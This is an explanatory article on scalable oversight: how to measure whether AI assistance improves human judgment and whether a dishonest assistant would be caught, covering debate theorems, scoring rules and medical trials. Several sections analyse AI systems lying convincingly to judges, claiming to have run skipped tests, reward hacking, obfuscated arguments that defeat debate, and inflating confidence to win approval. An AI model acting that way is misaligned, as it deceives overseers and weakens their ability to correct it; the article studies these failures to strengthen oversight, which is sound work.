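# Does AI Assistance Improve Human Judgment, and Would a Dishonest Assistant Be Caught? What the Experiments Show

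## Two questions to ask about an AI assistant

In AI-assisted judgment, an AI system advises a person, who then makes the final decision. A doctor might read a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis, or a journalist might check a rumour with a chatbot. Companies that build AI systems pay people to rate their models' answers, and increasingly give these raters another model to help. Medical researchers, psychologists and AI safety researchers have all run experiments on AI-assisted judgment, though they have not all measured the same thing.

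*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case from Google DeepMind. Online raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini models had given to users were accurate. Without AI help, the raters were right 75.1% of the time on average. The researchers also built a fact-checking model that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a rating. On its own, the model was right 87.7% of the time. In later rounds, the raters saw parts of its output while they worked.

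The first question is whether raters make fewer errors with the model than without it. The second is whether they would notice if the model argued as well as it could for a wrong rating. Raters can make fewer errors with the model and still fail to notice when it misleads them. A rater who copied the model's rating every time would have scored 87.7%, which is 12.6 points better than the average rater alone. But the same rater would have accepted every wrong rating the model gave, so a deliberately misleading model would have succeeded easily.

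The *judge* is the person who gives the verdict, and the *assistant* is the AI system that supplies advice, an argument or a critique. In some experiments, a weaker AI model takes the judge's place. *Uplift* is the judge's accuracy with assistance minus the judge's accuracy without it. *Incentive compatibility* means that the assistant is rewarded at least as much for telling the truth as for telling its *best available lie*, which is the false claim it could make that the judge is most likely to accept. To measure either, researchers need a *ground truth*, an answer key that they trust more than the judge or the assistant. Jain and colleagues used labels from especially careful human raters.

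### Why alignment researchers need both answers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and much of it depends on people like these raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their scores, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning more approval from a judge by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

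Uplift matters here because a judge who cannot recognise a good answer has no useful reward to give. But a high average does not settle whether training will go wrong. Suppose that raters with an assistant are right 95% of the time. Training pushes a model towards whatever the raters approve of, and if the remaining 5% of verdicts follow a pattern, training can find it. **

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether one method gives a weak judge a more accurate signal, and describes this as a "narrower prerequisite" for the larger argument about safe training.

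*Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, usually with the help of AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) aim for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on it.

Nobody can directly test how well people supervise AI systems that outclass every expert, so researchers study smaller versions of the problem. In *sandwiching*, non-experts use a model to try to match experts, and their answers are checked against the experts' answers. Many studies, including *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), use a fixed answer key instead of experts. In *consultancy*, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a worst case of training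 on human feedback, the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. A coin toss decides which answer the adviser defends in *random consultancy*, while the adviser chooses in *open consultancy*. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks the winner, in the hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend. Other experimenters leave out the argument and deliberately insert wrong advice, called a *planted error*, to look for *over-reliance*, which means accepting the assistant's advice when it is wrong and the judge alone would have done better.

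Ordinary chatbot use is closest to open consultancy. A person typically reviews one model's answer, with no opponent to challenge it (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*).

### Accuracy, uplift and the honesty advantage

Take a question with two possible answers and an assistant that argues for one of them. Four numbers describe what follows:

- A0 is the judge's accuracy without assistance.
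- q, the *honesty rate*, is the share of cases in which the assistant argues for the true answer.
- w_T is how often the judge accepts the assistant's claim when it is true.
- w_F is how often the judge accepts the assistant's claim when it is false.

The "claim" is the assistant's own verdict. If the fact-checking model rates a false sentence as inaccurate, its claim is true.

The judge can be right in two ways. In a share q of cases the assistant argues for the true answer, and the judge is right by accepting it, which happens with probability w_T. In the remaining 1 − q the assistant argues for the false answer. Rejecting it leaves only the true one, so the judge is right with probability 1 − w_F. Together these give the assisted accuracy:

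A(q) = q·w_T + (1 − q)(1 − w_F)

Uplift is the difference from the starting point:

U = A(q) − A0

Uplift can't be measured without A0. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that a judge who does well after a debate may have already known the answer.

The *honesty advantage* is how much more often the judge accepts a true claim than a false one:

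G = w_T − w_F

Medical statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. For a diagnostic test, it is the share of sick patients who test positive minus the share of healthy patients who do. Here the judge is the test, and true claims correspond to sick patients. G is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who accepts true and false claims at the same rate. It is negative if the assistant's false claims are more convincing than its true ones.

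Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine proposed the accuracy formula in 2001 for experiments in which people try to tell lies from truths. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine describes it as accuracy on truths times the proportion of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the proportion of lies. Accuracy measured at one proportion of lies therefore does not carry over to another.

Suppose two judges are each right 60% of the time alone. Judge X believes everything the assistant says, so w_T and w_F are both 1. Judge Y weighs the arguments and accepts 75% of true claims and 35% of false ones. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, X reaches 90%, an uplift of 30 points, and Y reaches 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 74%, an uplift of 14. X is much more accurate with the assistant, but X's honesty advantage is 0 and Y's is 0.40.

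If the assistant argues for the truth only half the time, X's accuracy drops to 50%, worse than working alone, while Y's is still 70%. The two judges are equally accurate when the assistant is honest about 72% of the time. Above that rate, X's blind trust gives better accuracy than Y's scrutiny.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe the same judge as X, which they call OpenTrust. The AI picks its answer and the judge always believes it. They argue that because current models are mostly truthful, always believing the AI would beat any oversight method that pairs a weak judge with a strong model, even though it provides no oversight. They conclude that judge accuracy is the wrong measure, and propose comparing the assistant's score for arguing the true answer with its score for arguing the false one.

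Three more judges, also with A0 = 60%, show how little a single accuracy figure can reveal.

| Judge | w_T | w_F | G | Accuracy at q = 0.9 (uplift) | Accuracy at q = 0.5 (uplift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: believes everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 90% (+30) | 50% (−10) |
| Y: weighs the arguments | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 74% (+14) | 70% (+10) |
| Accepts four claims in five at random | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 74% (+14) | 50% (−10) |
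| Ignores the assistant | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 60% (0) | 60% (0) |
| Answers if sure, otherwise defers | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 92% (+32) | 60% (0) |

With the mostly honest assistant, the judge who accepts claims at random is exactly as accurate as Y. Both score 74%, so nobody could tell them apart from that figure alone.

The judge who ignores the assistant still has an honesty advantage of 0.20, because a person who knows something agrees with true claims more often than with false ones. In general, this starting value is 2·A0 − 1. An honesty advantage above zero therefore does not prove that the assistance helped anyone catch a falsehood.

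The last judge in the table knows the answer to one question in five and, without help, would guess at the rest. With the mostly honest assistant, this judge beats both the assistant alone and the unaided human, but the honesty advantage is still 0.20 because all the protection comes from what the judge already knew. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that this strategy accounts for part of the gains in an earlier sandwiching study, and point out that it stops providing meaningful oversight as models grow more capable. On questions where the judge knows nothing, the strategy is the same as Judge X's.

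### What a coin toss measures

Set q to one half and the accuracy formula simplifies:

A(½) = ½·w_T + ½·(1 − w_F) = ½ + G/2

So a study that assigns the assistant's side by coin toss measures the honesty advantage, G, even if it reports only accuracy. G is twice the accuracy minus one, which for Judge Y's 70% is 0.40.

We can check this against real data from lie-detection research. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 people who judged truths and lies without special aids or training. They correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. So w_T is 0.61, w_F is 0.53 and G is 0.08, which predicts 54% accuracy for an even mix of truths and lies. This matches the overall figure the paper reports. An even mix is the norm in this research; *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls it "ubiquitous". If nine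 in ten statements had been honest, the same acceptance rates would have given about 60% accuracy, even though people were no better at spotting lies.

A study of a mostly honest assistant measures little besides w_T. At q = 0.9, raising w_T by ten points raises accuracy by nine points, while raising w_F by ten points lowers it by only one. The estimate of w_F is also imprecise, because such an assistant argues for the wrong answer on only about ten of 100 questions, which gives a standard error of roughly 15 points. More questions would reduce that error but would not help readers of a study that reports only overall accuracy.

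The coin toss also has a drawback. Its results are a poor guide to how well people will do with an ordinary chatbot, which is right far more than half the time. A level of trust that would help people using the chatbot would badly hurt their accuracy under a coin toss. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues regard random consultancy as a weak baseline for other methods to beat.

All these comparisons assume that w_T and w_F stay the same when q changes. Some support comes from *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, in which Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest messages in three experiments. Each time, accuracy rose in a straight line with that share, as the formula predicts. But people who learn that an assistant often misleads them may well become warier. According to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection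 Accuracy* (Levine, 2021), suspicion lowers accuracy on truths and raises it on lies, and the two effects roughly cancel. Suppose suspicion lowers both of Judge Y's acceptance rates by ten points. Accuracy with the mostly honest assistant falls from 74% to 66%, which reduces uplift, while the honesty advantage stays at 0.40 and the coin-toss accuracy at 70%.

### Mistakes, lies and incentives

"Honesty rate" is a slightly misleading name for q, because q falls whenever the assistant argues for a wrong answer, including when it got the question wrong itself. The assistant is lying only if it has the right answer and argues for a wrong one. Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction based on what the system knows. They call it a mistake when a system does not know that its output will cause harm, and misalignment when it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance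 by giving confident answers that it knows are incorrect but that survive human scrutiny.

For the judge, a mistaken assistant differs from a dishonest one in w_F. A mistaken assistant did not choose its error to be convincing, and it may show signs of that error. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and used agreement among the runs as a measure of confidence, which predicted fairly well whether the rating was right. An assistant that knew the truth and argued against it could give the same false rating in all 50 runs and leave out the evidence that would expose it.

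So w_F measured on mistakes probably understates w_F for skilful lies. This is uncertain because honest errors tend to fall on hard questions, where the judge is weak too. On the 280 sentences about which the model was least confident, the raters' majority verdicts were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 80.6% overall. A liar who must argue about whatever question comes up will sometimes get easier ones, on which the judge might be harder to fool.

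Even an experiment with real lies gives an average over the lies it included. Suppose one kind of lie makes up a tenth of the false claims, and Judge Y accepts it 80% of the time and the others 30% of the time. The average is still 35% and the honesty advantage still 0.40, but Judge Y accepts that kind of lie five percentage points more often than the truth. An assistant trained to win acceptance, with no penalty for getting caught, would do better to tell that lie than to tell the truth. G can therefore be positive even when incentive compatibility fails.

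Zhang and colleagues design reviews that accept a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the AI uses, and accept a true claim from an honest AI with probability at least 1 − γ. The honesty advantage is then at least 1 − γ − δ against the best available lie as well as the average one. For this guarantee to hold, somebody must supply checks with a known chance of exposing an error and must know how often people carry them out wrongly.

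The term "incentive-compatible" also has another meaning in some of the same papers. In experimental economics, a scheme for rewarding participants is incentive-compatible if they do best by reporting what they really believe. Michael and colleagues scored their human judges this way, using the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Ignoring that penalty, a judge who is 70% sure expects a score of −0.88 for saying 70% and −1.10 for saying 90%, so exaggerating lowers the expected score. The scores counted towards a leaderboard but did not affect the judges' hourly pay.

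That rule gives the judge a reason to be honest. Incentive compatibility, in the sense that matters for oversight, is about whether the assistant has a reason to be honest. In the same experiments, each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's side, whether or not that side was true. This score rewards persuasion, so it favours honesty only if a well-argued truth persuades the judge at least as well as the best available lie.

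## What theory says about when honesty pays

Incentive compatibility comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term in 1972. Roger Myerson and others later proved that any outcome strategic people reach under one set of rules can also be reached under another set that makes telling the truth everyone's best choice. This result is called the revelation principle.

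In the formal definition, an agent has private information θ and sends a report r, and its payoff u(r, θ) depends on both. The rules are incentive-compatible if no false report beats the true one:

u(θ, θ) ≥ u(r, θ) for every θ and every r

The dominant-strategy version requires honesty to be the agent's best choice whatever it knows and whatever anyone else does. A weaker version requires honesty to be the best choice only on average, given what the agent expects of others. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) uses the stronger version for AI systems because an overseer has no access to a system's starting beliefs.

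For an AI assistant, θ is what it knows about the right answer, r is what it argues, and the payoff depends on the judge's verdict. Incentive compatibility therefore depends on both the judge and the reward. An assistant can be honest even under rules that reward lying, so its honesty is no evidence that the rules reward honesty.

### When a lie pays more than the truth

Suppose the assistant earns 1 when the judge accepts its claim and loses c when the judge rejects it. A successful lie also earns a bonus b, because the assistant gets something from the false answer besides approval. It might save itself work, for instance, by claiming to have run tests that it skipped. The expected payoffs are:

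Truth: w_T − (1 − w_T)·c

Lie: w_F·(1 + b) − (1 − w_F)·c

Take a judge who accepts 84% of true claims and 63% of false ones, and set b to 0.5. The honesty advantage is 0.21.

| Cost of rejection (c) | Truth earns | Lie earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.575 |

The judge believes the truth much more often than the lie, but with no penalty the lie still earns more. Honesty pays only once c exceeds 0.5. In general, it pays when

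G·(1 + c) > b·w_F

If the assistant gains only from acceptance, b is 0 and only the sign of G matters. If there is a bonus and G is 0, no penalty can make honesty the better choice, because it falls equally on truths and lies. A small G is nearly as bad because it requires a large penalty. If the judge accepted 80% of lies instead of 63%, c would have to exceed 9. At that level, an honest assistant would lose 0.6 per claim on average and would do better to say nothing, if the rules allowed it.

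The judge in the table rejects 37% of lies, but it also rejects some true claims, so a rejection doesn't show that the assistant lied. If the assistant argues for the truth nine times in ten, the judge rejects about 14 true claims and 4 lies out of every 100 claims. Rejecting the lies avoids four errors, but any given rejection is probably of a true claim.

Identifying a dishonest assistant takes a longer record. This judge rejects 16% of the claims of an assistant that always tells the truth and 37% of the claims of one that always lies, so about 50 verdicts would be enough to tell them apart with a 4% chance of error either way. If an assistant lies one time in ten, the judge rejects 18.1% of its claims, and distinguishing that from 16% takes about 4,000 verdicts. Even then, somebody has to know that 16% is the normal rate for an honest assistant. The number of verdicts needed grows with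 the inverse square of the gap between the two rejection rates. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) gives the same inverse-square rate for detecting an AI system that exaggerates its confidence.

A judge can doubt many lies without deterring any, because deterrence requires a consequence. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that in their model, detection changes only what the overseer believes, so the system has no reason to stop. Suppose an audit exposes one lie in ten and never accuses an honest assistant. With c at 0, the lie's advantage in the table is 0.105, so a fine above 1.05 removes it. The same audit would deter lying even if the judge believed everything, but the fine would have to exceed 5.

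### The best available lie

The 63% is an average over whatever false claims the experimenters used: a model's own mistakes, errors they wrote themselves, or answers they told a model to defend. The honesty advantage that matters for incentives uses the best available lie instead:

G* = w_T − the highest w_F among all the lies it could tell

As Judge Y's case showed, an average overstates the protection when some lies work better than others. If one kind of lie succeeds 78% of the time here, the honesty advantage drops from 0.21 to 0.06, and the penalty needed in the example rises from 0.5 to 5.5.

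The assistant can also choose when to lie, telling the truth on questions the judge knows well and lying on the others. An honesty advantage averaged over questions hides this. The formal definition doesn't allow such averaging, because it requires the truth to win for every θ.

Training can produce the most convincing falsehoods without any intent to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do safety research, warns that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The errors that remain after training may therefore differ greatly from those sampled before it.

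A lie is "available" only if the assistant can think of it and defend it under questioning, which limits the problem. But more lies become available as models improve, and any search by experimenters can miss the best one. True claims may also become more convincing as models learn to argue, so a fair test compares the best lie with the best case for the truth.

### Measuring the assistant's score instead of the judge's

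Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues turn this comparison into a metric that they call the *agent score difference*. After hearing the assistant, the judge gives a probability for the answer it defended. Call this p_true if that answer was true and p_false if it was false. Then:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

In the example, the judge believes a truthful assistant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The difference in log probability is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to one.

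A positive score difference means that honesty earns more. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also use the difference to model how an assistant would respond. A perfect reward-seeker would always tell the truth when the difference is positive, however small it is. In one version of their formula, a somewhat erratic reward-seeker defends the truth with odds of p_true to p_false, here 4 to 3, so it is honest 57% of the time.

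In OpenTrust, the judge believes everything, so p_true and p_false are both 1 and the score difference is zero. The reward would not discourage lying. Accuracy can still be high. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose its side on a sample of grade-school maths problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

They also argue that judge accuracy is equivalent to their metric in debates where both sides speak at once but not in consultancy, and that earlier experiments were therefore wrong to use consultancy as a baseline for debate. This is only partly right. If a coin toss assigns the consultant's side, and the consultant scores 1 when the judge accepts its claim and 0 otherwise, then its score difference is G, which the coin toss ties directly to the judge's accuracy. The protocol that does better on one measure then also does better on the other.

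The same is true of the Brier score, a squared-error score that they used in their experiments. Their Brier formula simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false). With a coin toss, the average probability the judge gives the correct answer is ½ + ASD/4, and the same equation holds for simultaneous debate. The earlier comparisons between debate and random consultancy still hold under either score.

The objection holds with log scores. A sceptic who gives true claims a probability of 0.30 and false ones 0.15 has a score difference of log 2, or 0.69. This is more than twice the difference for the judge in their example, because the difference between log scores depends on the ratio of the probabilities. But the sceptic gives the correct answer an average probability of 57.5%, compared with 60% for that judge. The objection also holds in open consultancy, where accuracy depends on how often the assistant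 chooses the truth.

The right score depends on how the assistant earns its reward. If the judge must give a yes-or-no verdict and accepts any claim rated above 50%, the judge in the 0.8 and 0.6 example accepts both claims. An assistant rewarded according to the verdict would then gain nothing from honesty, even though the score difference is positive.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small experiment in which GPT-4o-mini judged stronger models on 100 maths questions. The Brier version of their metric, which has a maximum of 2, was 1.37 to 1.42 for debate and 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy. The judge working alone scored 1.24, so most of debate's figure reflects what the judge could already work out. The results also depend on how well the models lied when told to. All of these figures are averages, and the researchers leave a worst-case version of the metric to future work.

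### What the debate theorems prove

Debate is meant to be a game in which honesty wins. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems, based on the hypothesis that lies are easier to refute than to defend. The game is zero-sum, but neither side has to lie, because both may defend the same answer.

In the theorem, the human judge is replaced by a fast algorithm that makes no mistakes. Alone, this judge can settle only the questions it can solve quickly. With one adviser to supply evidence, it can settle questions whose answers are quick to check, a class called NP. With two debaters who take turns, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if that would take an astronomically long time.

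For example, Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice does the same for that half, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge tests. If Alice's first answer was right, Bob has no winning reply. For a number 1,000 binary digits long, the process takes about 1,000 rounds, while checking every number in the range would be infeasible.

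The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly, and care only about winning, which means b is 0 in the payoff example. It also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may not, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They expect debate to work once judges are good enough, and they call it an empirical question whether humans are.

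Without the assumption of unlimited computing power, debate faces a further difficulty, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. She and her opponent, Bob, both know from a quick test that the claim is false. To defend it, she divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which, and neither debater can do that. He guesses, Alice divides that range again, and the debate almost certainly ends on a true statement, so Alice wins even though both debaters know she is lying. Such arguments are easy to produce and nearly impossible to refute, and according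 to the paper, they also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

**Writing out every step.** *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge examines only that step. The honest side needs a manageable amount of computing even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. The method works only if there is a complete argument that humans can check.

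This version of debate allows for judges who disagree. In one example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning, leaves one out as flawed, and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob objects, raters vote on the study, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her estimate. The proof requires that small shifts in the raters' opinions cause only limited shifts in the conclusion. Under that condition, an honest debater gets a true claim accepted at least 60% of the time, and a false claim is accepted at most 40% of the time against an honest opponent. The honesty advantage is therefore at least 0.2 against the best lie, and repeating the debate increases it.

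The number of judgments is fixed, but even in a favourable case the protocol as printed calls for roughly 20 million judgments of the disputed step. A more serious limitation is that the raters' opinion counts as the truth. If three quarters of them wrongly think a sound study is flawed, Alice wins by predicting their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some subset of questions.

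In the 2025 protocol, called *prover–estimator debate*, Alice again divides her claim into parts, but Bob now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and bets that his number is too high or too low. Suppose one part in ten is false and nobody knows which, so Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that this is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero, so obfuscation no longer earns her anything.

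But Bob could also cast doubt on a good argument this way. To win, an honest Alice needs a *stable* argument, meaning one where small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A proof that fails if any one of its 1,000 steps is wrong is far less stable, and the protocol may reject it even if it is correct.

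The resulting guarantee is weaker than showing that honesty is a dominant strategy. It assumes Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds a good response. If nearly all questions have stable arguments that Alice can find, she ends up answering all but a small fraction of the questions correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a correction in July 2026, after three of them found an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

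**Honesty on every question.** *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counted as supportive. Bob can check one of the papers she counted, chosen at random, and have at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would overturn it. Bob can then win by showing that her argument is too fragile.

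If the debate goes three levels deep, his chance of catching her falls to about one in 64, so the debate has to be run many times. The benefit is that honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides on each individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and taking the answers as given. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops related proofs for a single AI system with no opponent.

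### Judges whose errors follow a pattern

In each of these proofs, a judge decides the last step, and the judge's answer counts as correct. Asking more people averages out random errors, but if most people make the same mistake, the majority answer will still be wrong however many are asked.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The protocol lets Bob overrule the human answer on up to that share of questions. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice then wins only if her argument would survive any such set of errors.

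The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer almost every debate into that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong nearly every time. This is the best available lie again, now within the single step that the judge has to check. ε is also hard to measure because many important questions have no answer key. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little, but this sets the value by what is practical rather than what is safe.

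Some evidence suggests that AI judges err more often by endorsing wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, wrongly endorsed answers made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 conditions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained human judges show anchoring and make statistical mistakes, and that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

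### Paying an AI for accurate confidence

An overseer might ask for a probability instead of an argument. A coding agent could report that it is 92% confident in a change, and the overseer could score the report once the result is known. Under a *strictly proper scoring rule*, like the logarithmic one that Michael and colleagues applied to their human judges, the agent gets its best expected score only by reporting its true belief. With the Brier score, for example, an agent that believes the chance of success is p but reports r expects to lose (r − p)² more than if it had reported p. Lovén proves that honesty is a dominant strategy under another family of such rules, but warns that this can fail if the agent also cares about something besides its score.

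Lovén and Tarkoma study an AI system that is scored for accuracy and also benefits from being allowed to act. In their example, the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the system on the scale of the Brier score. If the overseer approves every report of 40% or more, a system that estimates its chance at 15% will report 40%, because the exaggeration lowers its expected accuracy score by only 0.0625. The overseer therefore approves every action to which the system gives more than a 10% chance.

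The overseer can correct the decisions by raising the bar to 70%. A system with exactly a 40% chance would now lose 0.09 by exaggerating enough to reach the bar, which equals its gain from approval. Systems with better chances get approved, and those with worse chances don't try to reach the bar. Every decision is correct, even though all the systems between 40% and 70% falsely report 70%. Lovén and Tarkoma credit the basic conflict to earlier work by Boutilier. They add a proof that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the best approval rule for the overseer also makes truthful reporting suboptimal for the system.

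This solution requires knowing how much the system values approval. If the true value is 0.16, the 70% bar lets through everything above 30%. If it is more than 0.36, no bar works, because a system with a 40% chance would claim to be certain. Likewise, an overseer who does not know the bonus b in the payoff example cannot set the right penalty.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a system would exaggerate its confidence if approval became steadily more likely as reported confidence rose. If the system gives autonomy a tenth of the weight it gives accuracy, it overstates its confidence by about five percentage points. Detecting that would take on the order of 400 scored outcomes. An overseer could restore honest reports by ignoring them when deciding which actions to allow, but then the reports would no longer help with that decision.

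Proper scoring has other conditions. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that a rule that makes honesty optimal for a risk-neutral agent may not do so for a risk-averse one. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proves its honesty result by assuming that an adviser's report does not affect the outcome that determines its score. A weather forecast meets that condition, because forecasting rain does not make it rain. But an assistant's argument is supposed to affect the judge's verdict. If that verdict also determines the score, the assistant can get the top score for a false answer by convincing the judge and reporting complete confidence.

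## Trials of ordinary AI assistance in medicine and fact-checking

Most experiments on AI-assisted judgment use an assistant meant to give correct answers. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give both groups similar cases, and let only one group use the assistant. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in accuracy between the groups can be attributed to the assistant, and that difference is an estimate of uplift.

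The estimate holds only for that assistant's honesty rate on those cases. Because the assistants were mostly honest, these trials also provide much less information about w_F than about w_T. The wrong advice came from the models' mistakes, and nobody chose it to be convincing.

Adding participants to a trial is of limited help in studying how people respond to wrong AI advice, because everyone sees the same few errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group saw diagnoses from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with step-by-step reasoning, and did 12 percentage points better than a group without AI. In that format GPT-4 was wrong about four of the 20 cases, so the trial can only show how radiologists respond to those four mistakes.

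### Doctors and patients with a chatbot

The best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found almost no benefit from AI assistance. In late 2023, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use Google and the usual medical references, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to +8 points.

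GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, yet the half of the physicians who had access to it scored barely higher than the other half. They may have asked it poor questions or rejected good advice, and an overall score can't distinguish between the two. GPT-4 also had an advantage when tested alone, because the researchers had refined their prompt beforehand, while the physicians improvised their questions.

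Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring scheme with a custom version of GPT-4. The model analysed each case and listed where its answer agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. The 70 clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered first and revised after seeing the AI's opinion, and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%.

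The 75% is the second-opinion group's score on their own first answers, before they saw the AI's, rather than the score of a separate control group. The rise to 82% therefore includes whatever they would have gained from a second look at the case without AI. After the clinicians saw the AI's opinion, their points for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases and down in 12.

The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of cases where the model had already seen the clinician's three diagnoses, its own list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Telling the model to disregard the clinician's answer did not always work. An assistant that repeats a judge's mistake as a second opinion does not help correct the mistake, and the judge is likely to accept that opinion.

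Gains have been larger in trials where physicians scored lower without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan that ended in May 2025, 58 physicians who had all taken a course on using language models averaged 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the assisted group. Since both groups took the course, the trial measures the effect of access to the model but not the effect of the training. The physicians without AI scored about 30 points lower than those in the American trials, so there was far more room to improve.

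Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases with 97 doctors. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with it, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Doctors in the AI group scored about 20 points below GPT-5 alone because they often kept a wrong answer after seeing its correct one. They answered before and after seeing its suggestion, and in the 178 instances where the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctor switched to a correct answer only 85 times.

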